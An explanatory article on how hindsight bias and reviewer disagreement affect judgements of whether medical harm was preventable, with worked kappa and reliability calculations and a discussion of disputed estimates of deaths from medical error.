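# Hindsight bias and reviewer disagreement in judging whether harm was preventable

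## What reviewers are asked to decide after a patient is harmed

In a retrospective case review, an expert judges medical care that has already ended. Hospitals use these reviews to learn from deaths and injuries, and researchers use them to estimate how often care injures people. Reviewers look for adverse events, which are harms caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. They usually then judge whether the harm was preventable, meaning that different care would have averted it. Often they also judge whether the clinicians met the standard of care, which is what a competent practitioner would have done with the information available at the time.

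Experts who read the same record often disagree about whether the harm was preventable. They also know how the case ended, which can make the care look worse than it was and the harm look more foreseeable than it was. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, observe that a finding of preventable harm is stressful for the professionals involved, who commonly dispute the committee's judgment instead of examining the case.

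An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. People rarely watch each action as it happens, so when a task ends badly, somebody has to judge from the log whether the agent erred or acted reasonably.

*Design of a retrospective patient record study* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Dutch national study reviewed a sample of 8,400 admissions to 21 hospitals. Half the admissions were of patients who had died. Nurses first screened each record for 18 warning signs, such as an unexpected death or an unplanned return to the operating room. If they found one, two physicians of the same specialty read the record independently and filled in a form. If the physicians disagreed, they discussed the case, and if they still disagreed, a third reviewer decided. The method derives from the Harvard Medical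 Practice Study, which examined records from New York hospitals in 1984.

### Five questions on one form

A review form may mix five questions:

1. Was there harm?
2. Did care cause it?
3. Would different care have averted it?
4. Was the care below the standard?
5. How likely was the harm, given what the clinicians could know at the time?

A hypothetical case shows why keeping them apart matters. A 30-year-old man comes to an emergency department after six hours of dull pain around his navel. He has no fever, his abdomen is soft and his blood tests are normal. The doctor thinks a stomach infection is the most likely cause, tells him to come back if the pain worsens or moves, and sends him home. Two days later, surgeons remove his perforated appendix, and he spends more than a week in hospital.

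The man was clearly harmed. It is less clear whether care caused the harm, because the infection perforated the appendix and the doctor only failed to stop it. Zegers and colleagues count a failure to diagnose or treat as a cause, so in their study he could have suffered an adverse event. The Global Trigger Tool, a common method of screening records for harm, would not count his case as one. The tool leaves out omissions because the list of things a doctor ought to do changes as medicine advances, according to *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a guideline on how to report such studies. Some researchers also think hindsight is especially likely to distort judgments about omissions.

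Different care would probably have averted the man's harm. A scan on the first evening might well have shown an inflamed appendix, and a surgeon could have removed it before it burst. Yet the care was arguably acceptable. If, say, 2 in 100 patients with his findings turn out to have appendicitis, the hospital would have to scan all 100 to catch those two, and the other 98 would be exposed to radiation without benefit. A competent doctor could reasonably decline to do that and rely on the advice to return. In that case, the care was acceptable even though the harm was preventable.

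In another hypothetical case, a man arrives with a fever, sharp tenderness low on the right side and a raised white cell count. The doctor sends him home without examining his abdomen or giving him advice, and by luck the inflammation settles. The care was poor and the risk high, but he was not harmed, so reviewers have no harm to attribute to care or to judge preventable. His case would fit Griffey and colleagues' definition of a no-harm incident, which reaches the patient and could have injured him but does not. Reviewers who select records by warning signs such as readmission or unexpected death would probably never open his. They see bad decisions mainly when those decisions ended badly, along with many reasonable decisions that also ended badly.

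The two men differ in decision quality, which is how well a choice fits the information and options available when somebody makes it. The outcome is what happened next, which also depends on facts that nobody had. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, describe a clinical example in which a doctor correctly gives a clot-dissolving drug after a heart attack and the patient bleeds into the brain. Their reviewers could record a problem in care that contributed to the death without calling the death avoidable. *Epidemiology of Patient Harms in New Zealand* points out that doctors in general practice sometimes knowingly risk one harm to avoid a greater or more lasting one.

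Reviewers need to know the outcome to answer some of the five questions. They cannot say whether there was harm without knowing what happened, or whether a scan would have saved the first man's appendix without learning that it was already inflamed. The questions about the standard of care and the likelihood of harm call for a foresight judgment, which uses only the information available before the outcome. A reviewer who has read the whole record must answer these two questions as if they did not know the outcome.

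Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe how a panel of 21 experts, 16 of them physicians, judged a case much like the first man's. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. The physician considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and agreed to try a constipation remedy first to spare her a scan. She returned the next day, and a scan showed an obstruction caused by a hernia. The experts concluded that the judgment depended on how likely the obstruction had been on the first day and how urgently it needed treatment. If the presentation had made it likely, most would have called the diagnosis delayed. If constipation had been far more probable, waiting might have been good practice. Zwaan and Singh add that most people would have approved of the physician's choice if the woman had only been constipated,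 even though the first day's record would have been the same.

The hardest of the five questions, the likelihood at the time, can settle whether the care was acceptable. The record may contain the least evidence on this question, since physicians do not always write down what they considered and why they set it aside. The answer is also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened.

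### What "preventable" has meant

Researchers have defined preventability in ways that involve the other questions as well as the third. Klein and colleagues, who studied a Dutch hospital committee reviewing deaths, call an adverse event preventable if "in retrospect", after a systematic analysis, it seems that certain measures could have averted it. Under this definition the first man's ruptured appendix is preventable because a scan could have averted it, whether or not any doctor would have ordered one. The reviewer may use everything learned afterwards, so even a perfectly careful reviewer cannot keep hindsight out of the judgement.

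This is a sensible question for a hospital that wants to prevent the next rupture, because a useful measure is worth adopting whether or not anyone was at fault for omitting it. Problems arise when the people concerned, or their employers, read the answer as a judgment of the doctor.

In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) asked their reviewers in Ottawa a narrower question. The reviewers rated, from 0 to 100, the probability that the patient would have survived until discharge if given care that a group of peers would accept as standard. Suppose the first man had died. If peers would not expect a scan for dull pain and a soft abdomen, then he received standard care and his death should score near zero, though it would still be preventable under Klein's definition.

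Kobewka's wording is better for judging clinicians, but it does not eliminate hindsight bias, because reviewers still know that the patient died when they decide what peers would have accepted. Kobewka and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that reviewers may have been too ready to attribute a death to a particular error, since every case ended in death.

*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed two sets of reviews in which reviewers answered different questions. The American reviewers estimated how likely it was that the patient would have been saved if care had been "optimal", a higher standard than care that peers would accept. The British reviewers estimated how likely it was that the death was preventable, but their question didn't specify a level of care. Griffey and colleagues now advise researchers to state whether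 they mean preventable in theory, under ideal conditions or in the actual context. These three judgements could differ for a patient who arrives on a crowded night when the scanner is out of service.

Another Dutch analysis, *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2011), counts harm as preventable when care fell below current professional standards. Under that definition, harm cannot be preventable if care was acceptable, so the first man's case must be recorded as either poor care or unpreventable harm. The reviewers judged all 22 surgical adverse events that arose from diagnosis to be preventable, with "missed appendicitis" among the examples, compared with about 35 percent of those that arose from operations. We cannot tell from these figures whether missed diagnoses reflect poor care more often than surgical complications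 do, or whether the difference arises because it is hard to call a diagnosis "missed" without having already decided that somebody should have made it.

Small changes in a form's wording can change the question reviewers answer. In 2009, Hogan and colleagues asked reviewers whether problems in healthcare had caused or contributed to the death, which is a question about causation. In 2012/13, they asked whether there was some evidence that the death was avoidable if those problems had not occurred. The share of deaths that reviewers judged more likely than not avoidable fell between the two rounds, and Hogan and colleagues list the new wording among several possible reasons.

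Reviewers' scores are also easy to misread. On the Dutch study's six-point scale, a high score means strong evidence of preventability. On Kobewka's scale, it means a good chance that standard care would have saved the patient. Neither score measures how likely the harm was beforehand. A reviewer might be 90 percent sure that a scan would have saved the first man's appendix, while the risk of appendicitis on that first evening was 2 percent. Someone who reads only "90 percent preventable" could easily conclude that the doctor should have seen the rupture coming.

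Nabhan, Elraiyah and colleagues (2012), in *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*, collected 132 definitions of preventable harm from 127 publications and sorted them into seven kinds. The most common kind, at 44 percent, was harm with an identifiable, modifiable cause. The researchers warn that this definition risks being circular, since it comes close to calling harm preventable when its cause is preventable. Another 16 percent counted harm as preventable if guidelines were not followed, even though that lapse may not have contributed to the harm. Eight definitions treated all harm as preventable. About half of the publications cited no source for their definition, and the review found no data on whether any of the definitions was valid.

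In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, stated that between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients in the United States died each year from preventable medical errors. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) reexamined the studies behind this claim. It confirmed that adverse events occurred in 2.9 to 3.7 percent of admissions, but it could not confirm the number of preventable deaths, because the original studies had not defined preventable adverse events and their researchers had not formally assessed the reliability of judgments about preventability. Physicians in one of those studies, the Harvard study, did separately evaluate negligence, errors in management and the extent of disability, according to *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991). Without a definition of preventable adverse events, it is hard to say what the Institute's figure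 includes, and the criticism does not establish whether the figure was too high or too low.

### Judgment, checklists and two kinds of error

Reviewers also use different methods to reach their answers. In an implicit review, the expert relies on overall judgment without written criteria, while an explicit review follows detailed rules fixed in advance. Griffey and colleagues also describe structured implicit review, where reviewers apply their own standards but use a form that directs them to particular issues and information. Manaseki-Holland's reviewers worked in roughly this way, going through set parts of the record before giving an overall verdict on the death.

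For the two men with abdominal pain, an explicit form might have boxes for a recorded temperature, an examination of the abdomen and advice about when to return. The second man's doctor would fail this check and the first man's doctor would pass. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the first doctor should have ordered a scan, unless the form had a rule for it. According to the study protocol *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, explicit criteria generally produce more agreement between reviewers, but they can miss finer aspects of quality, and the choice of criteria may itself be biased.

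Greater agreement among reviewers is welcome, but it reduces only random error, in which some reviewers rate a case too high and others too low. It doesn't correct a bias that shifts all their ratings in the same direction. Suppose ten reviewers estimate how likely appendicitis was on the first man's first evening, when the true figure was 2 percent. If their estimates range from 0 to 5 percent and average 2, the average is correct, and adding reviewers makes it more stable. But if knowing about the rupture pushes all ten estimates to around 30 percent, the average is also around 30, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same knowledge would not lower it.

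The usual statistics detect disagreement between reviewers but can miss hindsight bias. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues divided the variation in preventability ratings into differences between cases, differences between severe and lenient reviewers, and a remainder that includes inconsistency. A bias that raised every rating by the same amount would appear in none of these, because it would change the average but not the variation. A bias that led all reviewers to raise their ratings of some cases more than others would be worse, because it would look like a real difference between cases.

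Nabhan and colleagues argue that hindsight bias inflated the agreement reported in the studies they collected, because reviewers judged preventability after the event. They do not measure the effect, but the reasoning is sound if knowing the outcome draws reviewers towards the same answer. A committee could then reproduce a shared mistake, which complicates Klein and colleagues' hope that professionals will more readily accept a committee's verdicts once it can reproduce them. In Kobewka's study, four physicians rated each death, which reduces the influence of any one severe or lenient reviewer, but all four knew that the patient had died.

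## How far reviewers agree on preventability

Researchers can measure random error by having different people, or the same people at different times, judge the same cases. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which the two judgments match. But some judgments match by chance. If two reviewers each picked 90 percent of deaths at random and called them unpreventable, they would agree on about 82 percent of all the deaths.

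### Working out kappa

Kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that reviewers reached with the agreement we would expect if each had handed out the same number of yeses and noes at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the judgments always match, 0 means they match as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means they match less often than that.

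A table from Klein and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. Their hospital's committee reassessed 50 records of patients who had died, without access to its earlier verdicts. It judged the preventability of 23 adverse events both times:

| | Second round: not preventable | Second round: potentially preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: not preventable | 5 | 1 | 6 |
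| First round: potentially preventable | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 23 |

The committee gave the same answer in both rounds for 15 of the 23 events (10 "potentially preventable" and 5 "not preventable"), so the observed agreement is 65 percent. It called 17 events potentially preventable in the first round and 11 in the second. If the answers in the two rounds were unrelated, both would be "potentially preventable" for 17/23 × 11/23, or 35 percent, of the events, and both would be "not preventable" for 6/23 × 12/23, or 14 percent. Expected agreement is therefore 49 percent, and kappa is (0.652 − 0.490) ÷ (1 − 0.490), or 0.32.

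With so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.65, so the committee's true consistency could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the scale in Mikdad, Hakkenbrak and colleagues (2024), in *Trauma-related preventable death*, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels are only conventions. Klein and colleagues call their result "poor" in the summary and "fair" in the discussion, so it is better to look at the number.

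Seven of the committee's eight changes of mind were from potentially preventable to not preventable, and one was the reverse. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. The committee may have grown more lenient, or the split may be due to chance.

### When nearly every case gets the same answer

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when almost all cases fall into one category. For Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, nurses screened 100 records twice for warning signs of harm. One of the signs was an adverse reaction to a drug. The published totals imply this table:

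| | Second round: no reaction | Second round: reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: no reaction | 92 | 6 | 98 |
| First round: reaction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The nurses' answers match in 92 percent of the records, but kappa is −0.03 because that is slightly less than would be expected by chance. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same totals would match in 92.2 percent of the records (0.98 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.06).

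The researchers also calculated a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which sets expected agreement at 50 percent, as if yes and no were equally common in both rounds. With two categories, PABAK equals 2 × observed agreement − 1, which gives 0.84 here. The nurses never once agreed that a drug reaction was present, even though 0.84 looks like excellent reliability. PABAK cannot show this because it is only the percentage agreement on a different scale. The nurses may still be good at recognising records that contain no reaction.

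Reporting agreement on each answer separately is more informative. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases in which both judgments are yes, divided by the total number of yeses in the two sets. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the noes. For the drug reactions, positive agreement is 0 out of 8 and negative agreement is 96 percent. For the committee's 23 adverse events, agreement is 71 percent on "potentially preventable" and 56 percent on "not preventable". *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch national record review, reports a positive agreement of 63.0 percent and a negative agreement of 75.4 percent between reviewers on whether an adverse event had occurred.

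This problem is common because reviewers usually find avoidable harm in only a small share of records. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners looked for avoidable harm in prisoners' medical records. Pairs of practitioners agreed on 92.9 percent of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 92 percent agreement.

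The practitioners and the study's own patient safety experts agreed on 69.0 percent of 335 cases (kappa 0.37). The practitioners agreed with one another on a higher percentage of cases, but with a lower kappa. They often reported harm where the experts saw substandard care that had hurt nobody, so some of the disagreement was about whether there had been any harm to prevent.

### Finding harm and judging it preventable

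The committee that Klein and colleagues studied was more consistent about whether an adverse event had happened. It found adverse events in 25 of the 50 records in the first round and 28 in the second. Of these events, 22 were the same in both rounds, although the table on preventability contains 23. The committee gave the same answer both times for 82 percent of the records, and kappa was 0.64. About half the records contained an adverse event, so this kappa isn't affected by the kind of imbalance seen with the drug reactions.

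The committee also gave the same answer for 21 of 22 events when asked whether the event might have contributed to the patient's death. It answered yes almost every time, so this much agreement could be expected by chance. Klein and colleagues did not calculate kappa for this question, but it would be exactly 0.

In this hospital, one specialist studies each record and presents it to the rest of the committee, and the committee decides together. The same specialist presented 31 of the records both times, and a different specialist took over for the other 19. The committee's two reviews agreed about as well on whether an adverse event had occurred when the presenter changed (kappa 0.66) as when the presenter stayed the same (kappa 0.61). But on preventability, kappa was 0.64 with the same presenter and 0.03 with a different one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the verdict on preventability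 depended largely on who presented the case.

The groups are far too small to establish that. The figure of 0.03 comes from 11 events, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.55. The committee gave the same answer for five of the 11. If it had stood by its original verdict of "potentially preventable" on just two more, kappa would have risen to about 0.24. The figure of 0.64 comes from 12 events and has an interval from 0.18 to 1, so the two intervals overlap widely. (The article puts agreement among these 12 events at 57 percent, but its other figures imply 10 out of 12, or 83 percent, so this is probably a misprint.)

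The overall kappa of 0.32 for preventability is safer to rely on, though its interval is also wide. It may overstate the method's reliability, because largely the same people in the same hospital judged the cases both times. An outside committee might well have disagreed more.

Recent studies still test agreement on small samples. For *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently checked 35 of 3,497 records, and the initial kappa was 0.59. After discussion, the reviewers agreed on all 35, which the article describes as agreement rising to 100 percent. But another pair of reviewers might have reached a different consensus.

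Larger studies suggest that even finding an adverse event can be difficult. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians, who read records from 51 institutions in New York State. Both physicians found an adverse event in 10 percent of cases, and in 12.9 percent they disagreed extremely about whether there had been one. Individual physicians found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9 to 43.7 percent of records, even after the researchers standardised the rates.

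The New York physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. This makes sense, because the record usually shows that a wound was infected, but deciding that a diagnosis was missed requires judging the care. The man with the ruptured appendix would be one of the harder cases.

Mikdad and colleagues found a similar gap in trauma care. They sent written descriptions of 36 deaths after severe injury to five outside experts: a trauma surgeon, an anaesthesiologist, an emergency physician, a neurosurgeon and a forensic physician. The experts judged whether the injuries were survivable and whether the death was preventable. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.47 for survivability and 0.30 for preventability. All five experts agreed on preventability in 15 cases, and they judged all 15 deaths not preventable. Each expert also listed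 errors in care, and their totals for the 36 patients ranged from 4 to 37.

Klein and Mikdad both suspect that reviewers disagree because the field has no clear definition of preventability. This is plausible, given how much the definitions vary, but neither study compared reviewers who had a definition with reviewers who didn't. Reviewers can disagree a great deal even when they have had the same training and answered the same question, as the British and American death reviews show.

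### How much of a rating comes from the case

Basic kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Griffey and colleagues give an example of a six-point preventability scale on which 3 and 4 are both a "close call", but only 4 counts as high preventability. Two reviewers who choose 3 and 4 nearly agree, but once researchers convert the scores to yes or no, their scores count as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 6.

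Reliability, or the intraclass correlation, uses the whole scale. Ratings vary partly because the cases differ and partly because of the reviewers, and reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the cases:

reliability = case variance ÷ (case variance + reviewer variance + residual variance)

Reviewer variance arises when some reviewers are consistently stricter than others. Residual variance is the remaining variation, including changes in a reviewer's judgment on a second reading and disagreements about particular cases between reviewers who are equally strict overall.

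Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated each part. In their British data, 22 hospital consultants wrote 653 reviews of 191 deaths among patients over 65 with respiratory complaints. In the American data, 13 physicians wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths in seven hospitals for military veterans. Hayward and Hofer had already used the American data in a 2001 paper on preventable deaths, so the two publications should not count as independent evidence.

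The training did not aim to make reviewers agree. It aimed to ensure that any remaining disagreements were differences of opinion, and not the result of misreading the form or missing part of the record. Reviewers then rated each death in five categories, from definitely preventable to definitely not, and again on a scale from 0 to 100. The variation in single reviews divided as follows:

| Reviews | Scale | Case | Reviewer | Residual |
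|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | Five categories | 27% | 14% | 58% |
| British | 0 to 100 | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| American | Five categories | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| American | 0 to 100 | 22% | 7% | 71% |

So roughly three-quarters of the variation came from something other than the case. The finer scale was no more reliable than the five categories.

Differences in how strict reviewers are account for little of the noise in their ratings. If a hospital could correct for them perfectly, the reliability of the British five-category ratings would rise only from 0.27 to about 0.32 (27 ÷ 85). No reviewer rated the same death twice, so we can't tell whether the residual variance comes from reviewers being inconsistent or from their holding different but stable opinions about particular cases. More careful reading might reduce inconsistency, but it wouldn't resolve stable differences of opinion.

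Reliability can be low even when reviewers are careful. When nearly all the deaths look unpreventable, the cases differ so little that modest rating errors can outweigh the differences between them. Half of the British ratings were 10 or lower on the 100-point scale. In the Ottawa study by Kobewka and colleagues, four out of five ratings were zero, and the reliability of a single review was only 0.14.

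Noise also makes extreme ratings more common. Reviewers called the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9 percent of both the British and the American reviews. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues then used a statistical model to remove the differences in reviewers' strictness and the residual error, and estimated how a typical reviewer would have rated each death. By this estimate, less than 1 percent of deaths were probably or definitely preventable.

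The figure falls because many of the high ratings were outliers. If one reviewer rates a death 60 and others rate it 10 or 15, the typical rating for that death is low. In the British data, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 28 before the adjustment and from about 7 to 18 afterwards, while the median hardly changed.

The adjusted figure still describes what a typical reviewer would think, and typical reviewers could be wrong. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue that the ratings can at most rank deaths from less to more preventable. They know of no evidence that a death with a rating of 40 had a 40 percent chance of being prevented.

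### Why one verdict may need twelve reviews

Averaging several reviews raises reliability because independent errors partly cancel out. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, the noise variance is three times the case variance, so we can call the case variance 1 and the noise variance 3. Averaging k reviews leaves the case variance at 1 but reduces the noise variance to 3/k, so the reliability of the average is 1 ÷ (1 + 3/k). Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use a reliability of 0.8 for decisions about a single death. To reach that level, 3/k must equal 1/4, which requires 12 reviews.

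The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any starting reliability r:

reliability of k averaged reviews = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Starting from 0.25, two reviews reach 0.40, four reach 0.57 and twelve reach 0.80. Getting to 0.90 would take 27.

Hogan and colleagues state that high reliability needs five or more reviewers per record, which seems to conflict with the figure of 12. The two figures differ because they start from different estimates of single-reviewer reliability. In Hogan's English study, two reviewers independently judged 486 of the 3,400 deaths, and kappa was 0.45 for whether the death was more likely than not avoidable. Kappa behaves roughly like a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no judgments, and putting 0.45 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.80 with five reviewers. But the interval around that kappa runs from 0.24 to 0.66, so the number needed could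 be from about 2 to 13.

Hogan's reviewers may have agreed more closely because they were experienced doctors with a day of training, written guidance and a structured form. They also discussed with an expert reviewer every death they thought might have been avoidable. If they did so before the researchers compared the reviewers' verdicts, some of the agreement may reflect the expert's opinion.

The formula accounts only for independent errors, not for a shared bias such as hindsight. It can also help check published figures. Kobewka and colleagues report that averaging four reviews raised reliability from 0.14 to 0.68, but the formula predicts about 0.39. I would not rely on the 0.68 without knowing how they obtained it.

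Few hospitals could arrange 12 reviews of every death. Comparing large groups of deaths requires fewer reviews per death, because errors also cancel out across cases.

### Agreement beyond chance

In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps from a national database. They agreed more than chance would explain (P < 0.0001) on whether the care was appropriate, whether there had been human error, and what part better monitoring could have played in preventing the mishap. The reviewers' type of practice, years of experience and previous involvement in such reviews made no apparent difference. The monitoring question was about one specific measure, and reviewers may find that easier to agree on than whether any different care would have helped.

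This is good evidence that expert judgments of harm are not arbitrary. But the P value only shows that chance is a poor explanation for the agreement. It doesn't measure how strong the agreement was. If all 42 anaesthesiologists read every report, each report yields 861 pairs of judgments, and with so many comparisons even slight agreement would be distinguishable from chance. The general practitioners who reviewed prison records for McFadzean and colleagues also agreed more than chance would explain, but their agreement was very weak, with an interval around kappa of 0.06 to 0.17.

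A doctor whose case is under review has reason to care whether a second reviewer would confirm the first one's verdict. The English death reviews, in which reviewers judged 3.6 percent of deaths avoidable, allow a rough calculation. Suppose that two reviewers each call 36 out of the same 1,000 deaths avoidable, with a kappa of 0.45. They would agree on about 96 percent of all the deaths, but they would both call the same death avoidable only about 17 times, compared with one or two times by chance. The second reviewer would therefore reject slightly more than half of the first reviewer's findings of avoidable death.

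In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) raise a similar doubt about a British government plan to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. They question whether reviewers can identify any one death as avoidable.

The result also depends on how researchers combine reviewers' judgments. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* describes a study of medical record review by Thomas and colleagues (2002). The number of reported errors fell when the researchers used three reviewers instead of one and required them to be highly confident that negligence had caused the event. Depending on the rule, the estimate of annual deaths from medical errors could be 50 percent lower or 30 percent higher than the Institute of Medicine's.

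If the two hypothetical reviewers of 1,000 deaths must both judge a death avoidable for it to count, the total is 17. If one reviewer's judgment is enough, the total is 55. The stricter rule protects doctors from one reviewer's mistaken judgment, but it also excludes any avoidable death that only one reviewer recognised.

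## How disagreement distorts counts of preventable deaths

When preventable deaths are rare, reviewers have far more chances to wrongly judge a death preventable than to miss a preventable one. Their mistakes therefore tend to inflate the count instead of cancelling out, even over a large number of deaths.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 deaths were preventable. A reviewer recognises 80 percent of the preventable deaths (her sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of the others (her specificity):

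| | Preventable | Not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Cleared | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 65 deaths as preventable, more than three times the true number, and only 16 of them (25 percent) were preventable. If none of the 1,000 deaths had been preventable, she would still have flagged 50.

Her mistakes would cancel out if she wrongly flagged only four of the 980 unpreventable deaths, a specificity of 99.6 percent. They would also cancel out if 200 of the deaths were preventable, because she would miss 40 and wrongly flag 40. Her total would then be right even though 80 of her verdicts were wrong. If 500 were preventable, she would count only 425.

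*Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals* (Kobewka, 2016), the thesis behind the Ottawa study, gives a more extreme example. If 1 percent of people have a disease and a test for it has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, 10.8 percent of people will test positive.

More reviewers help if their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among three reviewers like the one above would flag about 25 deaths, 18 of them preventable.

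The voting rule can make a large difference to the count. In a 1988 American study by Dubois and Brook, which Kobewka summarises, three physicians judged each of 182 deaths from stroke, pneumonia or heart attack. At least two of the three thought the death was probably preventable in 27 percent of cases, but all three thought so in only 14 percent.

### Random error around a cut-off

Reviewers often rate preventability on a scale, and researchers then count deaths rated above a cut-off as preventable. *Overestimating Outcome Rates* (Hayward, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) used data from published studies to simulate how much random error inflates such counts. The simulation compared the majority verdict of three reviewers with the result expected from 50 reviewers per case. When the average of three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.45, the majority verdict overestimated the rate of preventable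 deaths by 50 to 100 percent. If 50 reviewers would put the rate at 4 percent, three might put it at 6 to 8 percent.

As a simplified example, suppose the true preventability scores of a large group of deaths follow a bell curve, with 10 percent above the cut-off. Random error moves some deaths above the cut-off and others below it. Because more deaths lie just below the cut-off than just above it, more move up than down. If the measured scores have a reliability of 0.45, nearly 20 percent of deaths will score above the cut-off. With 50 reviewers as reliable as these, the figure would be about 11 percent. If half the deaths truly lay above the cut-off, equal numbers would cross in each direction and the count would be correct.

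According to Hayward and colleagues, the overestimate is generally substantial when the true rate is below 20 percent. They add that statistical methods can correct it by allowing for measurement error, so researchers do not need 50 reviews of every death. For example, if several reviewers judge the same deaths, researchers can estimate how much of the spread in the ratings is noise and remove it.

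The "true" rate in these simulations is the rate a very large panel would report, so it would include any hindsight bias its members shared.

### Two corrections to one estimate

Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, had already corrected for this kind of error in real reviews, using the 383 reviews of 111 veterans' deaths that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later reanalysed. Kobewka explains that Hayward and Hofer deliberately included extra patients with abnormal blood salts or toxic levels of the heart drug digoxin, then adjusted the results to allow for this. They left out patients admitted for comfort care and those with advanced cancer.

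Their estimates differ greatly depending on what they count:

| What the estimate counts | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable | 22.7% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6.0% |
| Preventable, after correcting for disagreement and skewed ratings | 1.3% |
| Patient would have lived three months in good cognitive health with optimal care | 0.5% |

The drop from 6.0 to 1.3 percent comes from correcting for measurement error. A few very high ratings had greatly raised the original estimate. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the reviewers disagreed.

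The drop from 1.3 to 0.5 percent comes from excluding patients whom better care would have saved but who would not have lived another three months in good cognitive health, not from reviewers' mistakes. For every 1,000 deaths, the statistical correction lowers the estimated number of preventable deaths from 60 to 13, and the prognosis correction lowers it to 5. The estimate of less than 1 percent by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reflects only the statistical correction.

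Newspapers reported that the new study put annual deaths from medical error in the United States at 5,000 to 15,000, compared with the Institute of Medicine's 44,000 to 98,000. This comparison is misleading because the Institute's figure included patients who would have died soon anyway, while the new study's figure left them out. Part of the gap therefore comes from a decision about whose deaths to count, and it would remain even if every reviewer were perfectly accurate.

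Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting the two groups of patients separately. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a later study that combined several reviews of hospital deaths. The study estimated that hospital error kills about 7,150 previously healthy people a year and that the other preventable deaths were among patients with less than three months to live.

### Leape's objections

Lucian Leape, a physician who had worked on both the Harvard study and the Institute's report, attacked Hayward and Hofer's study in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001), he calls it "ethically indefensible" to treat an error as less important because the patient was going to die anyway. He also thinks the three-month figure is irrelevant to safety, since the purpose of analysing a death is to protect later patients from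 the same error.

These are good reasons not to use the 0.5 percent as a measure of how much errors matter, but they apply only to the correction for prognosis. If reviewers wrongly judged a death preventable, counting it is still a mistake, however long the patient had left to live.

Leape also objects that the sample, elderly veterans from seven hospitals, was too small and unusual to support national estimates, which is a serious limitation. He adds that the central result rests on only seven patients, about 6 percent of 111. That calculation is too simple because the 6 percent had already been adjusted for how the researchers chose the cases, but 111 deaths are still few. Of these, 49 had only one review and 33 had two, so the evidence about disagreement comes mainly from a small number of deaths with many reviews.

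Leape objects that the researchers did not assign the multiple reviews at random. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues say that reviewers worked from randomly ordered lists, and that the number of reviews varied partly because busy clinicians were hard to schedule. However, the researchers had also selected 35 deaths for a substudy that aimed for 4 to 14 reviews each.

The most technical objection came from two Harvard statisticians Leape consulted, who thought several steps in the analysis had made the estimate too low, including a conversion to and from log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and averaging on this scale gives less weight to one high rating among several very low ones. Suppose four reviewers put the chance of preventing a death at 1 percent and a fifth puts it at 50 percent. The ordinary average is 10.8 percent, but averaging the log-odds and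 converting back gives about 2.5 percent.

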